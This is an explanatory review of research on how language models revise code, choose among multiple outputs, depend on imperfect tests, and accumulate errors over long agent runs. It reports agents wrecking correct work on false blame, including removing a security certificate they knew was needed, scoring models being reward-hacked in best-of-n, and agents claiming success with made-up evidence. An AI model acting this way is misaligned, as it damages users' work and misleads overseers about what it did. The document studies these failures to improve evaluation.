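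This direction represents Qwen's prediction that a program is buggy, which is often wrong. Adjusting it trades false alarms for missed bugs without improving the model's ability to tell buggy programs from correct ones. More accurate signals may exist. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) points to evidence that activations contain information about output quality that can differ from the model's stated confidence. A tool could in principle use such a signal to decide when to revise.

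Both models in the bug-fixing study are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the prompt didn't include the purpose of each program. Without that information, even a skilled programmer could mistake intended behaviour for a bug.

### Reviews with a written requirement

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, November 2026) gives a much better picture of current models. Farrag had six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, review short Python and Java programs, each with a written requirement. The models had to decide whether the program met the requirement and, if not, explain the problem and propose a fix.

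The reviewers accepted only 0.8% of the faulty programs. In 93.1% of the 3,643 reviews that correctly rejected a faulty program, the proposed fix passed the tests. For the programs with the strongest tests, the fix passed in 85.1% of such reviews.

The reviewers also rejected 16.0% of the programs labelled correct, but some of these rejections were justified. Farrag checked the disputed programs against their requirements and found real defects in 79 of them. Correcting the labels lowered the false alarm rate to 5.9%. Stronger models raised fewer false alarms. With the original labels, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs, compared with 18.6% for Haiku 5.5.

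Trying to fix a correct program can break it. The reviewers proposed 406 fixes for programs labelled correct, and 17.5% of them failed the tests or did not run. When Farrag excluded the programs that turned out to be defective, 121 fixes remained, and 28.9% of those failed or did not run.

Suppose a team has 100 programs, 10 of them faulty, and applies every fix without running any tests. As a rough estimate from these rates, the reviewers would fix about 9.2 of the faulty programs. They would also reject 5.3 of the 90 correct programs and break about 1.5 of them. The number of working programs would rise from 90 to almost 98.

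A review that repairs about 92% of faulty programs and breaks 1.7% of correct ones helps as long as fewer than about 98% of the programs are correct beforehand. A second review would start almost at that limit. The remaining faults would also be ones that the first review had missed or failed to fix, so the second could easily do more harm than good. If only one program in 100 is faulty to begin with, even the first review breaks more programs than it fixes.

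These results are far better than Qwen's damage rate of 42.4%, but newer models only partly explain the difference. Farrag's reviewers knew what each program was supposed to do. The programs were also short exercises from well-known collections, most of the faults had been planted, and the models may have seen correct solutions during training. Results would probably be worse on large projects with vague requirements.

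### Checking the alleged fault first

When a model reports a fault, the safest next step is to test that claim on the original program. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected a greatest common divisor function, explaining that it would keep calling itself with the same numbers when given 35 and 21. Running the function once with those inputs would confirm this. If it had returned 7, the correct answer, there would have been no reason to change it.

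Models don't reliably test the original work by themselves before revising it. Farrag tested a coding agent running GPT-6.2 Astra that had permission to run code. It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only that. Running only the fix can't show that the original was faulty, though it can show that the fix works. The agent accepted none of the faulty programs but rejected 18.2% of those labelled correct.

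Asking the same model for a second opinion helps a little. When Farrag repeated 167 reviews that had rejected a correct program, 28 changed to acceptance. A model can also write the missing tests, but they may repeat its misunderstanding of the task. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, notes that tests written by Reflexion, an early system, had a false-positive rate of 16.3% on a set of short Python problems.

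*Feedback Over Form* (2026) found that, even with tests, models of 1 to 3 billion parameters did more harm than good when they kept revising programs that had already passed.

### False alarms from other people

False alarms can also come from a colleague, a log file or the agent's own notes. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to them, using 365 tasks they built in which an agent has correct work and then receives a message or file that wrongly blames that work for a problem. The agent can't reach the systems that hold the facts needed to check the claim, so the best response is to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

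In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate for an error. The agent finds that there is no replacement and recognises that removing the certificate would disable the site's secure connections. It removes the certificate anyway, which disables them.

Mao and colleagues tested 14 recent models in Claude Code. The worst, MiniMax-M2.7, damaged correct work in 60% of runs. Weaker models tended to accept the blame and act on it. Stronger ones often found the evidence that supported the existing work and damaged it anyway. Agents were more likely to damage work they had just finished than work that came with saved evidence, which is a good reason to record why a result is correct. A safeguard that monitored runs for warning signs reduced the harm by 74%.

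The tasks are deliberately difficult because no local check can disprove the claim that the program has a bug. But any request to find and fix the bug suggests that there is one. It would be more neutral to ask the model whether the program meets its requirement and to tell it that leaving the program unchanged is acceptable.

### Vague and specific feedback

People often ask a model to improve something without saying what is wrong with it. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) tested such requests over 12 turns. The study used four models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 8B, and gave them 50 tasks in each of three areas, which were scientific ideas, code and mathematics. Some prompts were vague, such as "improve it" or "refine it". Others asked for something specific, such as more novelty, faster code or more detail in each step of a proof.

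Further turns mostly made code worse. The better models' pass rates were highest on the first turn and often fell to nearly zero by the fourth. Under vague prompts, Claude's programs grew to more than 40 times their original length. Asking for a specific quality changed that quality but did not keep the programs correct. In the runs that asked for speed, Claude's pass rate started at 90% and then collapsed like the others. Asking for speed can even make programs slower if nobody measures the result, as happened in an experiment described in *Beyond Passing Tests* when CodeLlama 70B revised its programs without supervision.

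The ideas were easier to steer, but sometimes they changed too much. When the researchers repeatedly asked Claude for a more novel idea about ocean currents, it went from swarms of small sensors to quantum-entangled organisms by the third turn. By the twelfth, it described the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography. A judging model's rating for originality rose from 6 to 9 out of 10, while its rating for feasibility fell from 5 to 1. Requests for a more practical idea worked better, with nearly perfect scores for clarity and feasibility by the eighth turn.

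In mathematics, accuracy depended heavily on how the prompt was worded. Asking for more detail in each step brought Claude to 76% accuracy by the last turn and Llama to 82%. Asking for an alternative method often left accuracy below 20%. With vague prompts, a model could find the right answer and later replace it with a wrong one. On one problem, Claude gave the correct answer, 14, from the third turn to the sixth, then changed it to 15 and did not change it back.

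The gain from asking for detail is plausible, since writing out each step can expose a mistake. But Llama 3.1 8B solved only 6.9% of these very hard problems at first, so its finishing ahead of Claude is surprising. A Gemini model graded all 12 attempts together, which makes the result less certain than an exact check of each answer would.

The set-up also made code look worse than it would in a normal conversation. After the first turn, the model received only its previous output and the request to improve it, without the original task, so it could easily drop a requirement or rename something the tests relied on. Someone revising a text or program over several turns can avoid this by repeating the original requirements each time and keeping a copy of the last version that met them.

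## How is one output chosen from many, and what slips through?

Regeneration needs a verifier as much as repair does, because a correct output among several attempts is useful only if the verifier picks it. The share of tasks that end with a correct output is therefore a product:

success rate = coverage × share of covered tasks on which the verifier picks a correct candidate

More attempts raise coverage but often lower the second factor, because the newly covered tasks tend to have one correct candidate among many wrong ones.

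### Coverage grows faster than selection improves

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, over as many as 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt. With 250 attempts, it produced at least one working fix for 56%, while the best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. However, the 56% figure depends on using the benchmark's own tests to identify the working fixes, and a programmer with a new bug would not have those tests.

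The researchers also tried 128 competition mathematics problems, where no test was available. Coverage for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. They then chose answers by majority vote, by a scoring model (a model trained to rate answers), or by a vote weighted by the scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from choosing the correct answer on 40.5% of problems to 41.4%.

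A vote stops improving because it picks the most common answer, which may be wrong. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a model that produces the correct answer with probability 0.2 and two wrong answers with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3. As attempts accumulate, the chance that at least one is correct approaches 100%, while the accuracy of the vote approaches zero. With only three attempts, at least one is correct 49% of the time, but a vote with random tie-breaking picks the correct answer 16% of the time, less than the 20% for a single attempt.

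Voting works much better when the correct answer is usually the most common one. On grade-school problems, *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) found a gap of only 3 points between coverage and voting after 1,024 attempts by the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

### Votes against judges

Voting requires answers that can match exactly, such as numbers. A model acting as a judge can also assess essays or programs. It can pick a correct answer that most attempts missed, but it can also reject the majority's answer when that answer was right.

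*Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) measured both effects on 81,390 stored sets of eight answers. A randomly picked answer was correct 42.5% of the time, and a majority vote was correct 63.8%. When most of the answers were correct, using a judge instead of a vote lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. When correct answers were in the minority, the judge's rankings helped, and rules that combined the rankings with the vote count did better than the vote alone.

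The advantage of judging can be small. In *GRACE* (2026), agents answered questions about tables of data, and a judge compared their answers in a tournament. The tournament picked a correct answer in 66.9% of 263 decisions, compared with 63.1% for a vote and 62.9% for a random pick. A correct answer was available in 77.6% of decisions, so the tournament achieved less than a third of the possible gain over a random pick.

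*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on software bugs. A model first criticises each candidate fix and drops the ones it rejects. It then compares the remaining candidates in pairs, and the method selects the one that wins the most comparisons. GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of bug reports, in one attempt. With eight attempts, at least one was correct for 79.0% of the bugs, and the method picked a correct fix for 76.4%, which is 78% of the possible gain over a single attempt.

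In theory, repeated comparisons can turn a weak preference into a reliable one. If a judge picks the better of two candidates 60% of the time, a majority of 25 independent comparisons is right about 85% of the time. But repeated comparisons by one model are rarely independent. If the judge misinterprets the bug, it will probably make the same mistake each time, and more votes will not correct it.

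Giving the judge more information can help even when adding more votes does not. For one fixed set of candidate fixes by Qwen3.6-27B, the judge recovered 40% of the possible gain when it saw more of the surrounding code, up from 24%.

### SELF-POT: the same candidates, chosen in different ways

SELF-POT, the October 2026 benchmark by Yang and colleagues, compares choosing among outputs with revising them across 350 tasks in four domains. The mathematics and programming tasks come from competitions, the workflow tasks involve operating simulated apps, and the terminal tasks involve typing commands. The researchers tested five low-cost models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3-Next-80B, GLM-5, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.5). Each model judged and criticised its own work, and the researchers counted the cost of every call, including those for judging and criticism.

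In one strategy, the model made two attempts, and a rule that needs no model chose between them. The rule was a vote in mathematics and the number of public examples passed (the sample inputs and outputs printed with the problem) in programming. In another strategy, the model made three attempts and then judged them. In the revision strategy, the model criticised its answer and then revised it unless it had found no fault.

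The table shows the average change in percentage points compared with a single attempt. The brackets show the number of tasks gained and lost, added up over the models.

| Domain | Tasks | Two attempts and a simple rule | Three attempts and a judge | Critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | +0.7 (3–1) | +4.0 (24–12) | +0.8 (2–1) |
| Programming | 100 | +6.2 (31–0) | −8.6 (18–61) | −0.5 (0–1) |
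| App workflows | 160 | −4.2 (49–83) | −4.6 (48–85) | −7.2 (11–34) |
| Terminal | 30 | 0.0 (3–3) | 0.0 (2–2) | −5.0 (0–3) |

The small change in mathematics with two attempts is not evidence for or against voting, because ties went to the earlier answer and the second could never outvote the first.

In programming, two attempts with public examples gained 31 tasks and lost none, while three attempts with a judge lost 61 tasks, far more than they gained. In 56 of those losses, the run submitted nothing because it ended without a valid choice, so poor judgment was not the main reason.

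Yang and colleagues then applied other selection rules to the same stored programs, so luck in generating the programs could not affect the comparison. Single attempts had solved 419 of 500 combinations of model and task.

| Rule for choosing among the stored programs | Correct submissions | Correct where candidates were mixed (98 sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 376 | 61 |
| Judge, or the first non-empty program if there was no usable choice | 437 | 78 |
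| Public examples | 453 | 94 |

At least one program was correct in 457 of the 500 cases, a coverage of 91.4%. Selecting with the public examples yielded a correct program in 99.1% of the covered cases, compared with 82.3% for the judge, and cut the cost of model calls by 12% to 49%. A tool that uses a judge should at least submit something when the judge fails to answer, since that alone recovered 61 tasks at no extra cost.

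Choosing by the public examples worked well even though they rarely singled out one program. Two or more programs tied for the top score in 465 sets, but the tied programs were all correct in 426 of these and all wrong in 26, so the tie-break could matter in only 13. Taking the earliest tied program gave 453 correct submissions, and asking the judge to break ties gave 452. Using the public examples to choose between only the first two programs gave 448, so the third attempt added little.

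These results depended on having examples that every correct program passes, which few everyday requests include. In mathematics, where no such examples existed, the judge with the same fallback picked a correct answer from 186 of 292 stored sets, and a three-way vote did so from 182. That difference could easily be chance, and the vote cost 12% to 21% less.

Revision had almost no effect on the mathematics and programming tasks. Only DeepSeek Flash and Qwen3-Next were tested, because the other models' context windows were too small. Across 320 tasks, revision corrected a mistake in one answer and introduced one into an answer that had been right. DeepSeek also recovered one answer that had been cut off, and lost one correct program when its critique used up the token allowance and the tool submitted nothing.

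In app workflows, actions cannot simply be undone, so revision meant a review after every two steps. DeepSeek solved 78 of the 160 workflows without reviews and 55 with them. The drop is too large to attribute to chance, but because these were separate runs, it does not show that reviews spoiled work that was going well. The strategies with several attempts compared written plans and carried out only one. GPT-OSS and MiniMax often failed to produce a usable plan or choice (MiniMax in 159 of 160 workflows), so their losses show little about the value of comparing plans.

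A stronger model was often better value than any of these strategies. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 of the 60 mathematics problems in single attempts at about 10 cents each, while DeepSeek with a judge solved 52 at about 18 cents each. In programming, DeepSeek solved 99 of 100 tasks with single attempts costing 1.3 cents, so extra attempts could solve at most one more.

### What a faulty test lets through

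Suppose a share p of outputs is correct and every correct output passes the test, but a wrong output also passes with probability f. Among all outputs, the share that is correct and passes is p, and the share that is wrong and passes is (1 − p)f. The share of accepted outputs that are correct is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If f is 0.05, the test rejects 95% of wrong outputs. On an easy task where half the outputs are correct, about 95% of the accepted ones are correct. On a hard task where only 2% are correct, that share falls to 29%, because the wrong outputs that pass the test outnumber the correct ones.

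*Odds Law* (2026) states this in terms of odds, the ratio of correct to wrong outputs. Passing a test multiplies the odds by the chance that a correct output passes, divided by the chance that a wrong one does. Here the factor is 1/0.05, or 20. Odds of 1 to 1 become 20 to 1, but odds of 1 to 49 become only 20 to 49.

Retrying until an output passes does not change these shares of correct and wrong passes for a given task. Each attempt has the same chance of being a correct pass or a wrong pass, so a first pass that comes after many attempts is no more trustworthy than one that comes early. The first pass takes about 2 attempts on average when half the outputs are correct and between 14 and 15 when 2% are.

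### Why retrying concentrates mistakes on hard tasks

Across a set of tasks, retrying does raise the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with p = 0.5, and half are hard, with p = 0.02, and f is still 0.05. The table shows the results for a tool that accepts the first output that passes and gives up after a fixed number of attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a correct output accepted | Tasks with a wrong output accepted | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
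|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 3.7% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 50.8% | 13.0% | 20.4% |
| 20 | 58.6% | 29.4% | 33.4% |
| No limit | 62.1% | 37.9% | 37.9% |

After about five attempts, the tool is mostly retrying hard tasks, where an output that passes is more likely to be wrong than correct. Going from 5 attempts to 20 raises correct outputs by 7.8 points and wrong ones by 16.4 points.

The best limit on attempts then depends on how much harm a wrong output does. If accepting a wrong output does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the best limit in this example is five, even if attempts took no time or compute. If the harm is four times the good, the best limit is two.

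*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found the same pattern in real programs. The researchers had models write 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, accepted the first program that passed the benchmark's original tests, and checked it against a much larger set of tests. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because easy tasks were solved early, leaving harder ones for later attempts. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison.

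One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed.

Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often, which limits what resampling can do for them. If 80% of a weak model's accepted programs are correct and a stronger model is right on its first attempt 90% of the time, no number of retries will let the weak model catch up. On HumanEval, several models were in this position relative to GPT-4o. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would have raised the limit.

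### How good are real tests?

Published error rates usually give the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which differs from f and depends on how good the outputs were to begin with. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) took 216 repaired programs that had passed the tests in LiveCodeBench and submitted them to an online judge with fuller tests, which rejected four (1.85%).

Tests for larger projects miss more errors. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of 877 fixes that had passed the checks in SWE-bench Verified. Running all the tests written by the projects' developers showed that 68 fixes (7.8%) were wrong. Newly generated tests, which compared each fix's behaviour with the reference fix's, flagged 260 as suspicious, 215 of which had passed the developers' tests. Reviewers examined 77 of the flagged fixes and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but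 could not decide about the other 51.

Most new tasks come without tests, so the model has to write them. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang et al., 2026) measured how well such tests work, using 619 software issues and 82,579 fixes already known to be right or wrong. Tests by GPT-5.6-sol rejected 88.6% of the wrong fixes, the best result of any model, but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Tests by Claude Opus 4.8 were more balanced, rejecting 74.1% of the wrong fixes and accepting 76.5% of the correct ones.

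By the odds rule, passing GPT-5.6-sol's tests multiplies the odds that a fix is correct by about 4.4, compared with 20 in the example above. If half the fixes are correct, about 81% of the accepted ones would be, but that share drops to about 8% if only 2% of the fixes are correct. These estimates are rough because the rates vary between tasks and Lu and colleagues left out issues that test-writing agents could easily reproduce.

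When a test rejects half the correct fixes, generating more attempts may not help, because the test can reject correct fixes systematically. If it requires something that no reasonable solution does, more attempts only give wrong outputs more chances to pass. For example, one issue concerned a web server that failed to start when a setting listed several addresses. GPT-5.6-sol's test required an error if the setting was empty, which the issue never asked for, so it rejected a correct fix. Unlike the official tests, it didn't check the order of the addresses, so it also accepted a wrong fix.

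Tests written by people have this flaw too. Brown and colleagues ran solutions listed as correct for 122 competition problems and found that the tests for 35 of the problems rejected at least one such solution.

### When best-of-n picks the wrong winner

When a scoring model picks the output, extra attempts can reduce accuracy even on a single task. The winner of best-of-n may score highly because it is good or because the scoring model overrates it. The more outputs there are, the more likely one of them is badly overrated. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

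Suppose 60% of outputs are correct, 39% are wrong and score lower than the correct ones, and 1% are wrong but score highest. Best-of-n picks a correct output if the n outputs include at least one correct output and none of the overrated ones, which has probability 0.99^n − 0.39^n. Accuracy is 60% with one output and rises to 94% with five, then falls to 53% with 64 and 37% with 100. The scoring model ranks 99% of outputs properly, so a test of its average accuracy would barely show the fault.

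*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version of this calculation. An output's rank by score, u, runs from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and Q(u) is the chance that an output at that rank is correct. The expected accuracy of best-of-n is the average of Q(u), with each rank weighted by n·u^(n−1), the probability density of the winner's rank. As n grows, almost all the weight moves to the top ranks. Accuracy can fall with larger n only if some higher-scoring outputs are less likely to be correct than some lower-scoring ones.

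Whether that happens depends on the scoring errors. If they follow a bell curve and are equally large for good and bad outputs, best-of-n keeps improving. If extreme errors are common enough, a very high score is eventually no longer evidence of quality, and accuracy returns to that of a random pick. It can fall even lower if the errors are largest for bad outputs.

The problem was rare in tests with up to 32 outputs. Gui and colleagues tested 13 scoring models on five kinds of task, for a total of 65 combinations. In six of these, the top-scoring eighth of outputs were less likely to be correct than the average output. All six involved writing short Python programs. One scoring model was most accurate when choosing between two outputs, and its accuracy was 5.9 points lower when choosing among 32. With another, picking an output at random was 17.1 points more accurate than picking the highest-scoring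 of 32.

The simplest way to limit the damage is to cap n. Gui and colleagues chose a cap using half the tasks, whose correct answers they knew, and tested it on the other half. In the six bad cases, the cap raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points over best-of-32. Measuring how often the scoring model ranked a correct answer above a wrong one identified the at-risk cases almost as well as looking only at the top scores.

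A second approach, soft best-of-n, picks an output at random but favors higher scores, so that one overrated output doesn't always win. It did about as well as the cap in the same six cases. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that a moderate amount of randomness helped, but no single amount was best for every kind of error. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) adjust how cautious the selection is based on how common extreme scores are. Their method needs no known answers, but Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the top scores alone predicted failures poorly.

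Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead penalise unusual outputs, because a scoring model is least reliable on outputs unlike those it learned from. They train a small network to predict the scoring model's internal activity on typical outputs. When the prediction is poor, the output is probably unusual, so the method lowers its score. On grade-school mathematics with a small Llama model, plain best-of-n peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 outputs. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%. Ignoring the scores and picking the most typical of the 512 outputs still gave 80.3%, so this scoring model added very little with that many outputs.

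Any such limit needs testing with as many outputs as a tool will use. A fault that affects only the highest-scoring one in a thousand outputs would rarely show up in a trial with 32 outputs, but could decide the winner in most sets of 1,000.

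## How do errors build up in a long agent run?

Errors build up in a long agent run because each step starts from the results of earlier steps. A short function is tested as soon as the model writes it, but an agent may take hundreds of steps before any test runs. If it misreads a file early on, it can do everything afterwards correctly and still fail.

### Small error rates over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, and a single error ruins the run. It completes 100 steps without an error with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. Now suppose the agent fixes 80% of its errors before they matter. Only 0.2% of steps then do lasting damage, and the chance of success rises to 0.998^100, or about 82%. With an error rate e, a share c of errors fixed in time, and n steps, the formula is

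success = (1 − e(1 − c))^n

The table applies it to an error rate of 1%.

| Steps | No errors fixed | 80% fixed | 95% fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.5% | 90.5% | 97.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 81.9% | 95.1% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 36.8% | 77.9% |
| 1,000 | less than 0.01% | 13.5% | 60.6% |

Fixing 80% of errors lets the agent work about five times as long with the same chance of success. So two agents that make the same number of mistakes can finish at very different rates. Snorkel AI, a data company, classified about 4,000 errors from 1,805 agent runs and found similar averages of 2.09 errors per passed task and 2.71 per failed task. In the passed tasks, agents recovered from 95.0% of their errors. That figure is high partly because a run that never recovered from a serious error would usually have failed.

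The formula assumes that steps are independent, so the chance of making or fixing an error is the same at every step, whatever happened before. This assumption is doubtful for agents.

### The half-life model

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a software task by how long it takes people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates the model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put this horizon at around 110 minutes for the best models of the time and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

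Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a very simple rule fits METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve. The rule is that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of finishing a task of length t is

success = 0.5^(t/T)

T is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Under this rule, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Ord took the fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that the agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

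Horizons are now far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in METR's November update, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If the half-life is 40 hours, the constant rule predicts 80% success on tasks of about 13 hours, but 99% success only on tasks of up to 35 minutes.

By then, Ord had already given up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, accepted new evidence for a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

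success = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Estimates of k were about 0.6 for most models and 0.37 for people. With a 40-hour horizon and a k of 0.6, an agent would succeed on 35% of 80-hour tasks, compared with 25% if its failure rate were constant. But it would reach 99% only on tasks of about two minutes. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better still, and its 99% horizon is about 20 times as long as the Weibull curve's. We can't yet tell from the data how often an agent fails at tasks well within its abilities.

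The measurements behind these curves are also rough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. As of January, METR (2026) had measured how long humans take for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. METR (2026) expects errors in these times to lower 80% horizons and raise the 50% horizons of the most capable models. That would widen the gap between the two and could make a constant failure rate look like a falling one.

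Human minutes are also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### Does an agent become more reliable as it goes on?

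Even perfect measurements of this kind could not show that an agent's failure rate falls during a task. Suppose an agent gets through each hour of an easy task with probability 0.9 and each hour of a hard task with probability 0.3, and half of all tasks are easy. It finishes 60% of one-hour tasks and 45% of two-hour tasks, so 75% of the runs that survive the first hour also survive the second. The agent appears more reliable in the second hour only because most of the hard runs have already failed, while its failure rate on each task stays the same.

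Running the same task twice helps separate the two explanations. In the example, the chance that two separate runs of a one-hour task both succeed is 45%, the same as the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. The two-hour run would succeed more often than that if the failure rate really fell during a task, and less often if it rose.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, applied this comparison to METR's repeated runs and found no evidence of a falling rate. The main analysis pointed to a rising rate for nine of the ten most capable models in METR's newer data, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, so a rising rate is far from established.

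The comparison also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption with chains of arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one number and adds another. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times in each of two versions, a 24-step problem and a 48-step problem that began with the same 24 steps. It got the shared steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but 573 of 800 runs of the long one. The difference was 31.5 percentage points for another open model, gpt-oss-20b, on chains twice as long.

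The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens for Qwen. Errors were also concentrated late in the runs. The share of Qwen's runs that got all 48 steps right was 49.5 percentage points lower than a constant error rate on each chain would have given. When Zhao supplied the correct result of step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new problem, the error rate returned to that of a short problem. Restarting from the middle can therefore restore accuracy, provided someone knows the intermediate result is correct.

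Errors already in the context can cause further errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) planted mistakes in a model's record of its earlier steps and measured its accuracy on later ones. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the model made, and larger models were also affected. This resembles anchoring on a single task, except that the model carries its mistakes into new steps. Reasoning models did not show the effect, but reasoning doesn't solve every problem with long tasks. Both of Zhao's models used it and still did worse on the longer chains.

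These are artificial tasks with one correct result per step. They show that errors at different steps aren't always independent, but they don't give an error rate that applies to an agent working on real software.

### How failed runs unfold

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through 1,794 agent runs on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. The runs used seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three different agent programs. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted a description of each run, then two people reviewed every failed run and chose the final labels.

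The decisive error is the one that determines the eventual failure. It need not be the first error, and the reviewers could identify it only with hindsight. Lock-in is the step after which the agent never recovered, although a better agent might have. In the 1,184 failed runs, the median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first visible sign of trouble at about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

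One agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without printing an error, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page in the wrong folder. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the version control program reported that the folder was not a repository.

This agent could have checked its location with one command. In 58% of failed runs, the decisive error was likewise that the agent ignored, forgot or misread available information. In another 33%, it was a lack of knowledge or skill.

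Only 18% of failed runs ended soon after lock-in. The table shows what the agents mostly did in the steps that remained.

| Main activity after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
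| Claimed success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents used the most resources when they repaired the wrong problem. Each repair could look sensible, but further repairs achieved nothing because the agent had misdiagnosed the cause. Made-up evidence of success was more common than it appears from the table, because it also occurred in runs where the agent mostly did something else. In total, 26% of failed runs contained made-up evidence, which is a good reason not to trust an agent's own report at the end of a long run.

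Successful runs had errors too, and in 71% of these runs the agent recovered from at least one. A successful recovery took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts took 12. Visible error signals, such as a failed command, appeared in about the same share of successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). But in 92% of successful runs, the agent responded to at least one signal while recovery was still possible, compared with 37% of failed runs.

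The gap probably overstates the difference in how the agents behaved. A successful run never locks in, so a response at any step counts. In a failed run, only a response before lock-in counts, and the first sign of trouble typically came after that point. Some failed agents ignored warnings, but others had no warning before lock-in.

Outside monitoring doesn't easily fill this gap. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read partial runs and judge whether they had already locked in. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the locked-in runs, or 28.8% when it was also given the task's main requirements. It rarely raised an alarm before lock-in.

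### Starting from another agent's work

A failed run leaves behind edited files, installed software and changed settings, and another agent may have to continue from there. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *SWE-Residual*. They had three models attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench and from DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, and kept 198 cases in which an agent declared the work complete although hidden tests still failed. Five other models then started from what those agents had left. They were given the original request but were not told about the earlier attempt.

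The table compares their success rates with those of the same models starting from scratch on the same tasks.

| Model | DeepSWE, from scratch | DeepSWE, inherited work | Terminal-Bench, from scratch | Terminal-Bench, inherited work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 14.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 38.1% | 14.3% |
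| GPT-6 Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 71.4% | 36.5% |
| Kimi K2.8 Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 42.9% | 20.6% |

Every model did worse with inherited work, by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points, even though the median inherited DeepSWE project already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. The models seem to have treated the existing work as a guide to what the task required, which Li and colleagues call acceptance bias. In 59% to 88% of the failed DeepSWE runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. When they started from scratch, the same models passed 73% to 88% of those tests.

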